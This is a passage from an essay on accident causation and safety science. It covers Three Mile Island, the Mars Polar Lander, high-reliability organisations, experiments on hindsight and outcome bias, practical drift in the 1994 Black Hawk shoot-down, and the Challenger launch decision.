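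The operators also had no gauge for the water level around the reactor core. In normal operation the vessel was always full, so nobody had thought one necessary. The operators judged the level from the pressurizer instead. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute, and the level in the pressurizer kept rising. Their training had taught them never to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water, because the pressure would then be much harder to control, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

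The reactor was losing water through the open valve. As the pressure dropped, some of the remaining water turned to steam, which pushed water up into the pressurizer. The operators saw the high water level there and inferred that the core had plenty of water when it was running short.

Other instruments could have corrected them. The pipe leading from the relief valve was very hot, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But a small leak often kept the pipe at around that temperature, and the shift supervisor attributed the higher reading to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour and a half behind.

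More than half the core melted in the accident. The relief valve had been open for two hours and 22 minutes when someone closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m. Perrow credits someone who had just arrived in the control room, although the operators' testimony leaves it unclear whose idea it was.

The Commission agreed with other investigators that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It said that "operator error" was a true explanation but did not identify the fundamental causes. The operators' training had not prepared them for such an accident, and they could easily have understood the written procedures as telling them to do what they did. They misjudged the plant's condition and overlooked evidence that they were wrong, but their judgment followed from what they had learned and from the gauge they had.

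Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island, each of which the crew could easily have handled if it had occurred alone. They are presumably the original loss of water to the steam generators, two closed valves on the emergency supply, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. Investigators concluded that the closed valves, which an operator opened after eight minutes, added to the confusion but did not significantly affect the outcome. The interaction that destroyed the core was therefore simpler than Perrow's count suggests. It required the stuck relief valve, the misleading light, a gauge that measured the wrong place and a rule against overfilling.

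Several people had already noticed this interaction. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling. There was no serious damage because the reactor was running at only 9% power and the crew closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the supplier then wrote a memo urging clear instructions for operators and warning that the same event at full power could uncover the core. An official at the nuclear regulator and an engineer at another electricity company raised similar concerns. The President's Commission found that none of these warnings led to new instructions for the plants.

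Hopkins (2001) concludes in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* that it was not. He attributes the accident to management failures, especially in passing on information. He also thinks Perrow's theory grew out of a wish to stop people blaming front-line operators, and says his own explanation does this equally well.

The Davis-Besse incident is strong evidence for Hopkins's argument. Perrow writes that the designers had not conceived of steam bubbles producing misleading readings, but by 1979 the supplier and the regulator both had descriptions of a rising level with falling pressure. Perrow can still argue that the crew faced a combination they could not understand in time, but Three Mile Island does not show that nobody could have prepared them for it.

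### Failure without a faulty part

Perrow's system accidents start with failures, though these can be small. Dulac and colleagues argue that an accident can happen without any component failing. Their main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in December 1999.

The lander had to cut its engines within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, or it might tip over. Sensors in its legs detected touchdown, but engineers knew that they also tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. The software apparently treated this signal as a real touchdown and switched off the engines when it began using the sensor data, about 40 metres up. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* gave the estimated crash speed as 50 miles per hour.

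Investigators had to infer all this because the lander sent no data during its descent. The review board also considered other explanations plausible, including difficult ground and a loss of control, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*.

Dulac and colleagues give a slightly oversimplified account in which the legs and the software both performed correctly. The legs produced the signals that such legs normally produce, and the programmers had been told that those signals meant a landing. According to a passage from the official report, reprinted in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the software was supposed to ignore the false signals, but the written requirement did not specifically describe them. The software therefore met the requirement as its programmers understood it but did not do what the mission needed.

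The requirement left out the effect of one working component on another. A defender of the component view could call the requirement the faulty part, but describing that fault means describing the interaction. Testing each component against its specification would not have found the fault, though testing the whole arrangement might have. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) reports that engineers corrected the wiring after a full test of the legs but did not repeat the test.

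### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from losses that the people concerned consider unacceptable. Leveson uses the example of a gun to show that safety also depends on a component's surroundings. Firing the gun is safe in an empty desert but not in a crowded shopping mall, although the gun is equally reliable in both places.

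Reliability and safety can conflict. At Three Mile Island the operators reliably followed their training and made the accident worse. Elsewhere operators have prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that didn't suit the circumstances, which makes them unreliable in the engineering sense but safe. Dulac and colleagues add that managers tend to praise or punish such people depending on the result.

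Backups improve reliability most when the components fail independently. A Lockheed L-1011 airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off all three oil plugs. Suppose each engine fails once in 10,000 flights. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a trillion flights. If a maintenance error also disables all three once in a million flights, that error accounts for almost the entire risk of losing all three, and making each engine more reliable will hardly reduce that risk. Backups help even less against a wrong requirement, because three computers running the Mars lander's software would presumably all have switched off the engines.

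Kroll and colleagues apply the distinction to AI with the example of a model that helped decide which American patients should receive extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's past treatment as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. Better predictions of cost would not have corrected this, because cost was the wrong thing to predict. Kroll and colleagues also point out that a more accurate model can do more harm when the system's purpose is harmful, as when better image recognition makes surveillance more effective.

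### Organisations with unusually good records

Another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, doubted that dangerous systems must have accidents. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which seemed to do hazardous work with very few accidents. These included two US aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grid managers and firefighting teams. The researchers argued that accidents were rare because members agreed on the importance of safety, learned from near misses and simulations, and had backups for both equipment and people.

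They also thought these organisations had solved a problem that Perrow believed might be unsolvable. Tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time for local discussion and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But interactive complexity requires local control, because only the people on the spot can make sense of a strange combination of small failures. Weick's answer was to train people so thoroughly in a shared way of responding that managers could leave decisions to them. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

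Dulac and colleagues reply that the sailor can stop a landing but not order one, which makes the decision fairly simple. More generally, they argue that the organisations in these studies were neither tightly coupled nor interactively complex. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake. In peacetime a carrier can delay flights or send them elsewhere. La Porte and Consolini wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is hard to reconcile with Perrow's definition of complexity. If Dulac and colleagues are right, these organisations' good safety records support Perrow's theory.

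They also criticise how Roberts identified such organisations. Roberts asked how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and an answer in the tens of thousands was enough to qualify. But a plant that could explode at any second has 86,400 chances to do so each day, so it could explode daily and still qualify with 86,399 successes. The number of accidents per unit of activity would be a better measure, and by that measure, they say, landing on carriers is relatively dangerous.

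The political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with the record of accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, who has a stake in the result because one of the theories is his, Sagan found the high-reliability theory inadequate. Sagan added that competing group interests and the limits of human reasoning make normal safety efforts less effective in risky systems. Hopkins objects that such additions replace Perrow's theory instead of extending it. His objection has some merit, since rivalry between departments can lead an organisation to ignore a warning even if its technology is simple.

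The habits of high-reliability organisations can still be useful. Kroll and colleagues recommend several, such as investigating small irregularities and valuing maintenance. They add that, as well as letting people raise concerns, an organisation has to agree beforehand to act on certain concerns without reopening the argument each time. The studies do not show that such habits would make a tightly coupled, poorly understood system safe.

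### Foreseeing a hazard and foreseeing a sequence

Cooper (2024), in *Rule-6 tames complexity*, complains that safety professionals have begun to treat accidents as "emergences" that nobody can predict or prevent, which he calls a form of "learned helplessness". He counters with six tests of complexity from the physicist Michel Baranger, the last of which requires an interplay between cooperation and competition. Cooper says he can't think of any management or production system inside an organisation that passes all six, so he concludes that organisations are merely complicated and that their accidents are predictable.

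The complaint is fair, but the argument for it is weak. Cooper illustrates the sixth test with the conflict between productivity and safety, citing the Deepwater Horizon disaster as the classic case, and most workplaces have some version of that conflict. Even if a system is merely complicated, people may not be able to predict everything it will do. Three Mile Island had designers, managers and a regulator, yet for more than two hours its crew misunderstood what the plant was doing.

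A better answer to helplessness is to separate hazards from the sequences of events that lead to them. A hazard is a dangerous state of the system, such as a reactor core without enough water. A plant with 1,000 parts that can fail has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and more than 41 billion possible sets of four, even ignoring their order and timing. Nobody can study them all, but many of the dangerous ones lead to the same few hazards, and people can guard against those. As Dulac and colleagues put it, shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. Leveson says that in forty years she has never met an engineer who believed that people could foresee and prevent everything.

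The hazard at Three Mile Island was foreseeable in this way. The Reactor Safety Study, a 1974 government report, had found that small leaks were much more likely than the huge pipe breaks that regulators concentrated on, and could have the same consequences. The President's Commission calculated from the study's figures that people should have expected such an accident after more than 400 reactor-years of operation in the United States. If the chance were one in 400 per reactor-year, for example, the probability of at least one accident in 400 reactor-years would be 1 − (399/400)⁴⁰⁰, or about 63%. Nobody needed to predict the stuck valve or the light. The Commission found that leaving the emergency pumps at full flow would have prevented the core damage even with the valve open.

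The same distinction helps with an apparent contradiction in Kroll and colleagues. They argue that people knew about the hazards behind the major disasters beforehand and failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. But, following Perrow, they also say that disasters can come from unforeseen interactions between components that work correctly. Both can be true if people knew the hazard but not the sequence. For example, Silicon Valley Bank's own risk staff found in a test that rising interest rates would endanger its bonds, and they responded by changing the assumptions in the bank's model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers rushed to withdraw their money, a sequence the staff did not need to foresee in order to recognize the hazard.

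Perrow can accept much of this, since he also regards Bhopal and Chernobyl as avoidable. But he blames Chernobyl on large mistakes by designers, managers and workers, while Kroll and colleagues say that investigators found no specific component failure and no departure from procedure by the operators. Perrow's theory also keeps some force where a safeguard against a known hazard creates a new one, as the zirconium did in the Fermi reactor, because the people who list the hazards may not know about the new one.

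People who know about a hazard may still not know what to do about it. Dulac and colleagues report that the space shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure, alone or together with a backup's, could destroy it. At any time, NASA had over 3,000 waivers in force that allowed it to fly with problems it had not completely resolved. After an accident, investigators could probably find a waiver or a memorandum about the component that failed. Perrow notes that investigators who find two suspicious conditions at a wrecked plant seldom check how many other plants have the same conditions but have had no accident. Without that comparison, they cannot tell whether managers ignored an exceptional warning or one of thousands that looked much the same at the time.

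## How knowing the outcome turns an action into an error

Accident investigators start work already knowing how things ended. A further argument against the component view begins from this fact, and it doesn't depend on complexity or on how parts interact. It would apply equally to one person using one simple tool. According to this argument, people who cause accidents are mostly doing what they and their colleagues do on days when nothing happens, and others call it an error because of what came afterwards. It has three premises:

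1. Local rationality: people's actions usually make sense given their knowledge, goals and limits at the time.
2. Ordinary variability: people constantly vary how they do a job, and the kinds of variation that usually lead to success occasionally lead to failure.
3. Judgement after the fact: people decide that an action was an error once they know that it ended badly.

If all three premises are true, errors are not a distinct kind of action that an organisation could find and remove in advance. The evidence for the premises is very uneven, and almost all the experiments concern the third.

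### Actions that made sense at the time

Herbert Simon proposed that people settle for an option that is good enough, given what they know and how long they have. Economists in the 1950s commonly assumed that people choose the best option available. According to Read and colleagues, Simon's view means judging a decision from the position of the person who made it.

The Three Mile Island operators cut back the emergency cooling because of their training and a misleading gauge. The crew at Davis-Besse had done the same thing eighteen months earlier. When two crews at different plants make the same choice, it probably has more to do with their situation than with their characters.

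An investigator who is free to credit people with any goal can make any action look sensible. The claim that an action made sense to the person at the time therefore needs evidence other than the action itself, such as what colleagues do in the same position. Fitts and Jones had such evidence when they found that practically all pilots sometimes confused their controls.

Local rationality explains many of the actions Reason calls mistakes and violations, but not those he calls slips and lapses. A pilot who raised the wheels while reaching for the flaps, for example, had no reason to raise the wheels. Read and colleagues report that people who made such errors were often as perplexed by them as the psychologists were.

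### The same behaviour on good days and bad

In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), Hollnagel argued that people at work constantly trade efficiency against thoroughness. A nurse would never finish her round if she checked every label until she was certain, so she relies on rules of thumb such as "the box looks right", "this usually works" and "someone else will check it later". These rules save time and almost never do harm. Managers tend to want efficiency before an accident and ask afterwards why nobody was more thorough.

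Whether a variation counts as an error can also depend on how much room there is for it. Visual Expert's *Understanding Human "Error"* gives the example of a driver who strays a foot from the centre of the lane. The car crosses into the next lane if the lane is seven feet wide, but nothing happens if it is twelve feet wide. Suppose the car is six feet wide and its distance from the centre is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one foot. The driver has half a foot to spare on each side of the narrow lane and three feet on each side of the wide one. With the same steering, the car will be over a line about 62% of the time in the narrow lane and about 0.3% of the time in the wide one.

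To tell whether a shortcut makes accidents more likely, investigators have to study ordinary shifts as well as those that ended in accidents. Suppose crews skip a check on 9,000 of 10,000 shifts, and ten shifts end in an accident, nine of them after a skipped check. An investigator can truthfully write that crews had skipped the check in 90% of accidents. But they also skipped it on 90% of all shifts, and the accident rate was one in 1,000 whether they skipped it or not. If they had skipped it on only 5,000 shifts, with the same ten accidents, the rate would be 1.8 per 1,000 shifts with the check skipped and 0.2 with it done, a ninefold difference. The accident files would look the same in both cases.

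Hollnagel based a programme he calls Safety-II on the study of ordinary work. It aims for as many things as possible to go right, whereas he defines the older approach, Safety-I, as trying to have as few things as possible go wrong. Safety-II treats people as a source of flexibility, where Safety-I mainly treats them as a hazard. Safety-II investigators find out how a job normally succeeds, then use that to explain the failure.

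Leveson rejects most of this. She says nobody practices Safety-I, because nearly every industry has always tried to prevent accidents before they happen. Hospitals, for example, introduce infection control without waiting for a crisis. She also finds "going right" too vague to be useful. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota while polluting the surrounding area, so more success in one respect need not mean less harm in another. Her most serious objection is that success teaches people only about conditions they have already met and tends to make them overconfident.

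The objection about vagueness is fair, although Safety-II's supporters describe the two approaches as complementary, and on that reading they need not claim that success guarantees safety. Leveson's point about success is harder for them to answer. On days when the relief valve at Three Mile Island closed properly, its indicator light was right, and anyone who studied only those days would have trusted the light. The comparison of shifts also needs both accidents and successes, and with only ten accidents, a difference of one or two could easily be chance. Leveson agrees with Hollnagel that people usually vary their work for good reasons, and she wants designers to keep the system safe when they do.

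### Experiments on hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more foreseeable than it had been. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, ran the founding experiments with university students in Israel. They read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes without learning what had happened. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that stated a different outcome as fact for each group, so three of the four read a false ending.

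Students who were not told the outcome gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. False outcomes also raised estimates. Students who had read that the Gurkas won gave that outcome a 38.4% chance, compared with 21.3% among those told nothing. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several groups of students. In every one, students who had been told an outcome rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

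The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of a sentence about British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, those who believed that the British had won gave it 5.78, and those who believed that the Gurkas had won gave it 4.11. Knowing about Three Mile Island may have a similar effect on people who read the Davis-Besse memo. It now looks like the one document that mattered, but its first readers did not know about the accident that makes it stand out.

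Learning an outcome can be a good reason to change an estimate, as Fischhoff acknowledged. Someone who hears that the Gurkas won may have learned something about fighting in mountains. His second and third experiments largely avoid this problem, because they asked what people would think without knowing the ending, and the ending was no guide to that. In the second, he asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, but knowing it still raised their estimates by 9.2 points on average. In the third, students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the ending, and the difference was 8.7 points.

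FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat this work and two failures. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people in 2021 and found a fairly large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tried the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12. The other failed replication has a very similar title and result, so it may be an earlier version of the Brazilian study.

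Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), covers many other studies that found the bias in laboratories and in real settings. The bias is probably real, but its size seems to vary a good deal with the people and the material. He concludes that warning people about it has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct what they knew earlier might. Promising to ignore the outcome therefore does little to protect an investigator from the bias.

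### The same care with a different ending

Hindsight bias affects how predictable an event seems, while outcome bias affects how good the decision seems and can occur even when everybody agrees about the odds. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested for outcome bias by telling people the odds.

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 American undergraduates rated the thinking behind 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should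 count, and seven said they should not, but the ratings of those seven still showed the bias.

Students judging medical decisions might suspect that the doctor knew more than they did, so a later experiment used gambles. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they thought better of his decision if they learned that he would have lost the gamble.

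The first experiment was tiny, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people and found the same bias (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

Knowing the outcome also affects how experienced professionals judge care. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. The proportion of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary. The severity of the injury significantly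 affected the ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Later studies suggest that the effect depends on how clear the case is. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 Dutch supervisors marked the reasoning of trainee family doctors on ambiguous cases. The average mark out of ten was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, with five or less a fail. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, 191 doctors rated four cases. A bad outcome lowered their ratings in three, but not in the one where the researchers had designed the care to be excellent.

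The effect can also be modest. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people the same hospital incidents and investigation findings but varied the harm to the patient. On a five-point scale, ratings of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 when there was little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. The number of punitive recommendations rose from 42 to 67. Patient-safety specialists were less affected, but ten of the 41 still chose a punitive recommendation after a death, compared with six after little or no harm. Ratings of how avoidable the incident was stayed at about four out of five whatever the harm. Everyone in the study already knew that something had gone wrong, which may have been enough to make the incident look avoidable.

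People also consider the conduct itself, sometimes much more than the result. Nobes and colleagues (2023) asked 300 people about a man who unintentionally killed a suspected intruder with either a bat or a gun. The victim turned out to be either a burglar or a family friend. The victim's identity affected blame only slightly, while people's view of how negligent the man had been affected it substantially. The strong form of the third premise, that the outcome alone makes an action an error, is therefore false. The evidence supports a weaker form, that the outcome affects whether people judge an action to be an error, especially when the conduct is hard to judge.

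### How the report is written

The investigator's account can then influence the people who decide what to do. In *Accident Report Interpretation*, Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018) gave each of 93 construction company employees one of three reports on the same real accident and asked for three recommendations. The original report was a single story centred on human error. The researchers wrote the other two, an analysis of the work system and a report that set out each person's account in full.

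| Report | Recommendations aimed at the people involved |
|---|---|
| Single story centred on human error | 27 (about 28%) |
| Analysis of the work system | 8 (8%) |
| Each person's own account | 5 (about 5%) |

Only readers of the original report recommended punishment, and they did so four times. Even their recommendations were mostly about the system. The two new reports also contained background facts that the original left out, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the information. Heraghty and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the style of a report determines which facts go into it. That is plausible, and it makes the result useful for anyone choosing between styles of report, but the result is weaker evidence that the words "human error" change what readers want done.

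According to Rutgers University's *News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes*, researchers reviewed 200 news articles about drivers hitting pedestrians or cyclists and found that small choices of wording consistently shifted blame towards the person walking or cycling.

### When a bad outcome is good evidence

These experiments do not show that the people in real accidents made no error. Caplan and colleagues found that anaesthetists judged identical care more harshly when the injury was permanent than when it was temporary. At least some of those judgements must have been wrong, but the design cannot show which. The anaesthetists may have been too harsh when the injury was permanent or too lenient when it was temporary. If they were too lenient, hospitals are overlooking poor care when patients recover.

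A bad outcome can also be legitimate evidence about a decision, as Baron and Hershey point out, when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Suppose workers do one job in ten carelessly, and that careless work causes an accident once in 100 jobs and careful work once in 1,000. In 100,000 jobs, careless work will cause 100 accidents and careful work 90. Someone who knows only that an accident happened should therefore raise the probability of carelessness from 10% to about 53%. It makes sense to open an inquiry at that point, but an investigator who assumed carelessness after every accident would be wrong nearly half the time. Once the inquiry has established exactly what the person knew and did, the accident adds no further evidence, and continuing to count it is outcome bias.

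In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthetists reviewed 48 reports of mishaps and agreed far more than chance would predict on whether human error was present. This suggests that "error" has a reasonably stable meaning within a profession. But reviewers who all read about the same injury could also agree because they share the same bias.

### Doctors with repeated claims

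In medicine, complaints and malpractice claims cluster heavily around particular doctors. Errors should not cluster this way if they come from situations and ordinary variation. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert and colleagues, 2016) examined 66,426 claims paid on behalf of American doctors over ten years and found that about 1% of doctors accounted for 32% of the claims. *Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints* (Bismark and colleagues, 2013) found that 3% of Australian doctors accounted for 49% of formal complaints.

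Chance alone would produce some concentration of claims, because most doctors have no paid claims in a given decade. The American figures come to about 0.07 claims per doctor, given roughly 900,000 doctors. If claims fell at random, about 7% of them would belong to doctors with more than one. The actual figure was 32%, which is far too high to be luck. Specialty explains some of the difference, since neurosurgeons were about twice as likely as specialists in internal medicine to have a further claim. But after adjusting for specialty and other characteristics, Studdert and colleagues found that doctors with three paid claims were about three times as likely to have another as doctors with one.

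People who hold the systems view have several replies. A claim depends on a patient's decision to seek money as well as on the doctor's conduct, so a brusque doctor may attract more claims than an equally skilled but kinder one. A doctor may also attract more claims because they stay for years in the same understaffed hospital or keep taking the most difficult patients. To separate the effect of the doctor from the effect of these conditions, researchers would need to follow the same doctors as they moved between hospitals. Some people accept that some doctors are worse than others and ask why hospitals keep employing them without supervision or retraining. This is a good question for a hospital, but anyone who asks it concedes that the individual matters. An account that left out differences between doctors would omit something that helps to predict harm.

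### Hard cases

The argument works best for a reasonable decision under uncertainty that happens to turn out badly, such as the heart operation.

A plain slip is an error even if nothing bad comes of it. A pilot who moves the wrong lever and immediately moves it back has still made an error, because the pilot meant to do something else. The outcome affects whether anyone else hears about it. Ordinary variability still applies, since even skilled people slip occasionally, but the third premise does not.

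When an operator is intoxicated, the second premise is true but does not excuse the action. If a sober driver crashes once in 100,000 trips and a drunk one once in 10,000, then 99.99% of drunk trips end without a crash, and most drunk drivers who crash will have driven drunk before without harm. But a drunk trip is still ten times as likely to end in a crash. The police also stop drunk drivers who have hit nobody, so the objection to drunk driving does not depend on the outcome. The systems view can point to other factors, such as the bar, the lack of a late bus or an employer who noticed and kept quiet, but these do not remove the objection to the driving.

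The argument does not cover deliberate harm. A nurse who poisons a patient has carried out a plan successfully, so by Reason's definition there is no error. The action may be locally rational, given the nurse's goals, which shows that an action can make sense without being justified. A hospital should still ask how the nurse obtained the drug and why nobody noticed, but the main part of any explanation is the nurse's intention to kill.

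The most difficult case is the breach of a standard that everyone knew beforehand. Dekker argues in *Just culture* that culpability is not a fixed feature of an act, and that the important question is who gets to draw the line. Hugh and Dekker (2009) go further in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence* and call a finding of negligence a construction made after the event. But people can construct a standard long before the event, as legislators do with blood alcohol limits. Under the New South Wales negligence law that Hugh and Dekker discuss, the test is whether a doctor's peers widely accepted the practice as competent at the time of treatment. That is the right test, even if expert witnesses who know about the injury find it hard to apply without bias.

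A useful test is whether a competent colleague who saw the action but not the result would have objected. If so, the judgement did not come from hindsight. A colleague would object to a surgeon ignoring a count that shows an instrument is missing. Colleagues on every ward in the hospital might accept the nurse's reliance on the look of the box, even though the written procedure forbids it. If her manager has watched her do this for years and objects only after a patient is hurt, the manager is applying an existing rule only because of the outcome.

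## How normal work moves towards the limits of safety

Safety researchers use the term drift for gradual changes in normal practice that use up a safety margin without anyone deciding to do so. For example, hospital managers may see nurses rely on the look of a box for years without deciding that nurses should work this way. Local rationality explains why one person's action made sense on one day, while drift describes what happens when thousands of such actions follow one another without causing harm. Each action makes the next a little easier to justify, until an ordinary slip is enough to cause a disaster.

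### Three boundaries

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, gave the best-known explanation of why normal work moves towards the limits of safety. He starts from the fact that instructions leave gaps. Whoever writes an instruction usually has one task in mind, while the worker has several under way and must decide how and when to do each. In practice nobody follows rules to the letter, and civil servants can use strict compliance as a kind of strike.

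Rasmussen pictures all the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. An organisation that crosses the boundary of economic failure goes out of business. If the work crosses the boundary of unacceptable workload, people can't or won't do it. If it crosses the boundary of acceptable performance, they lose control of the process, and there may be an accident if they can't recover in time.

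Inside this space, people constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas. These variations gain an overall direction because managers encourage the ones that save money and workers keep the ones that save effort. Both preferences move the organisation away from bankruptcy and overwork and towards the limit of safe performance, even if nobody wants more risk or notices it.

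The safety boundary is also the hardest to see. An overspend shows up in the accounts, and exhausted staff complain. But hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence, so someone can weaken one layer without any visible effect. How close a worker is to an accident then depends on what people in other departments have done to the other layers, which the worker may have no way of knowing.

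Rasmussen's example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, lorry companies routinely sent excess loads, and the passenger department let too many people aboard, which all made the ship less stable. Other managers had moved it to a port where the crew had to dock differently, and had put the crew under time pressure. Rasmussen believes that if someone had prevented the act that set off such an accident, another act would very likely have set one off later. This is hard to test, because nobody can repeat the ferry's operations with the doors closed to see whether an accident would still happen.

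### The Black Hawk shoot-down

The shoot-down that Scott Snook studied took place on 14 April 1994 (Dekker and colleagues wrongly give the year as 1993). Two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. All four aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone to protect Kurdish refugees. Controllers in an AWACS, a radar aircraft, were supposed to track all aircraft in the area.

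The F-15 pilots believed there were no friendly helicopters in the zone. When their radar picked up a low, slow aircraft, they queried it electronically and got no consistent reply, for reasons the Air Force never fully explained. They twice reported the contact to the AWACS, but nobody aboard told them about the Black Hawks. The lead pilot flew past once, mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. They fired after the wingman answered "tally two", by which he later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters.

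In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey looked for the local practices that left the F-15 pilots badly informed.

| Who | What they did | Why it seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Black Hawk crews | Entered the zone before fighters had searched it | They had an official exception because they made the trip so often, but nobody told the fighter pilots |
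| Black Hawk crews | Stayed on the radio frequency for aircraft outside the zone | They did not know they should change, and their commander understood this as a safety measure because they lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios |
| AWACS controllers | Did not hand the helicopters over to the controller for the zone | The helicopters usually stayed briefly near the border, so two handovers probably seemed a waste of effort |
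| Head of the F-15 squadron | Did not seek out the helicopters' flight times | F-15s did not fly the low-level missions on which they might meet helicopters |
| Task force commander | Assumed that every fighter squadron had those times | He flew with an F-16 squadron whose head had gone out of his way to get them |

The operation had gone more than three years without an accident. On 14 April the helicopters flew much deeper into the zone than usual. The controller responsible for them thought they were still near the border, because he did not recognise the code word for their destination and did not look it up. Skipping the handover had saved work and done no harm as long as the helicopters stayed where he expected them to be.

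Snook called his explanation practical drift. People slowly depart from the written procedure, and the new way comes to seem legitimate because repeating it causes no trouble. The theory fits the missing handover well, although part of Snook's account is disputed. He blamed a broken computer terminal, which had forced two controllers to sit apart. Leveson and colleagues reply that controllers did not normally hand helicopters over even when they sat side by side.

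Other factors in the accident did not involve drift. In 1991 the task force abolished the post responsible for coordinating the Army and the Air Force and did not replace it. The Army had given the fighter pilots training photographs of its helicopters taken from the ground, which were of little use for identifying them from above. Six months before the shoot-down, helicopter pilots complained that fighter pilots kept locking radar onto them and asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots, but they got new radios only after the accident.

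The lead pilot's haste is the hardest thing to explain as innocent adaptation. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review for Congress by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), reports that the pilots had a duty to tell an officer aboard the AWACS about any unidentified aircraft, and that this officer could have stopped the attack. About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored such an officer's order to break off an interception, and the director of operations had reminded pilots of the duty. Officials told GAO that the helicopters posed no threat and the pilots had no need to hurry. One suggested that rivalry with F-16 pilots had encouraged a rush to shoot.

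These officials spoke after 26 people had died, and some had their own conduct to defend. But the reminder came before the shoot-down, so at least one competent colleague had objected to this behaviour without knowing how it would end. However, a member of the accident board's staff said that pilots may not commonly have made such reports. If so, the omission was partly local practice too. Snook's conclusion that nobody did anything abnormal fits the helicopter crews better than the lead pilot. The military investigated 14 officers and court-martialled one, the senior director aboard the AWACS, who was acquitted.

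### Challenger and the 24 flights before it

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the process by which people come to see a practice that violates safety norms as normal because it has repeatedly not led to disaster.

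On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching the next morning because they feared that freezing weather would make the boosters' O-ring seals fail. Managers overruled them, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had openly documented O-ring erosion on earlier flights, but each safe return made it look more acceptable. The launch had also slipped several times, and people who wanted a delay now had to prove that launching was unsafe, whereas previously someone had to show that it was safe.

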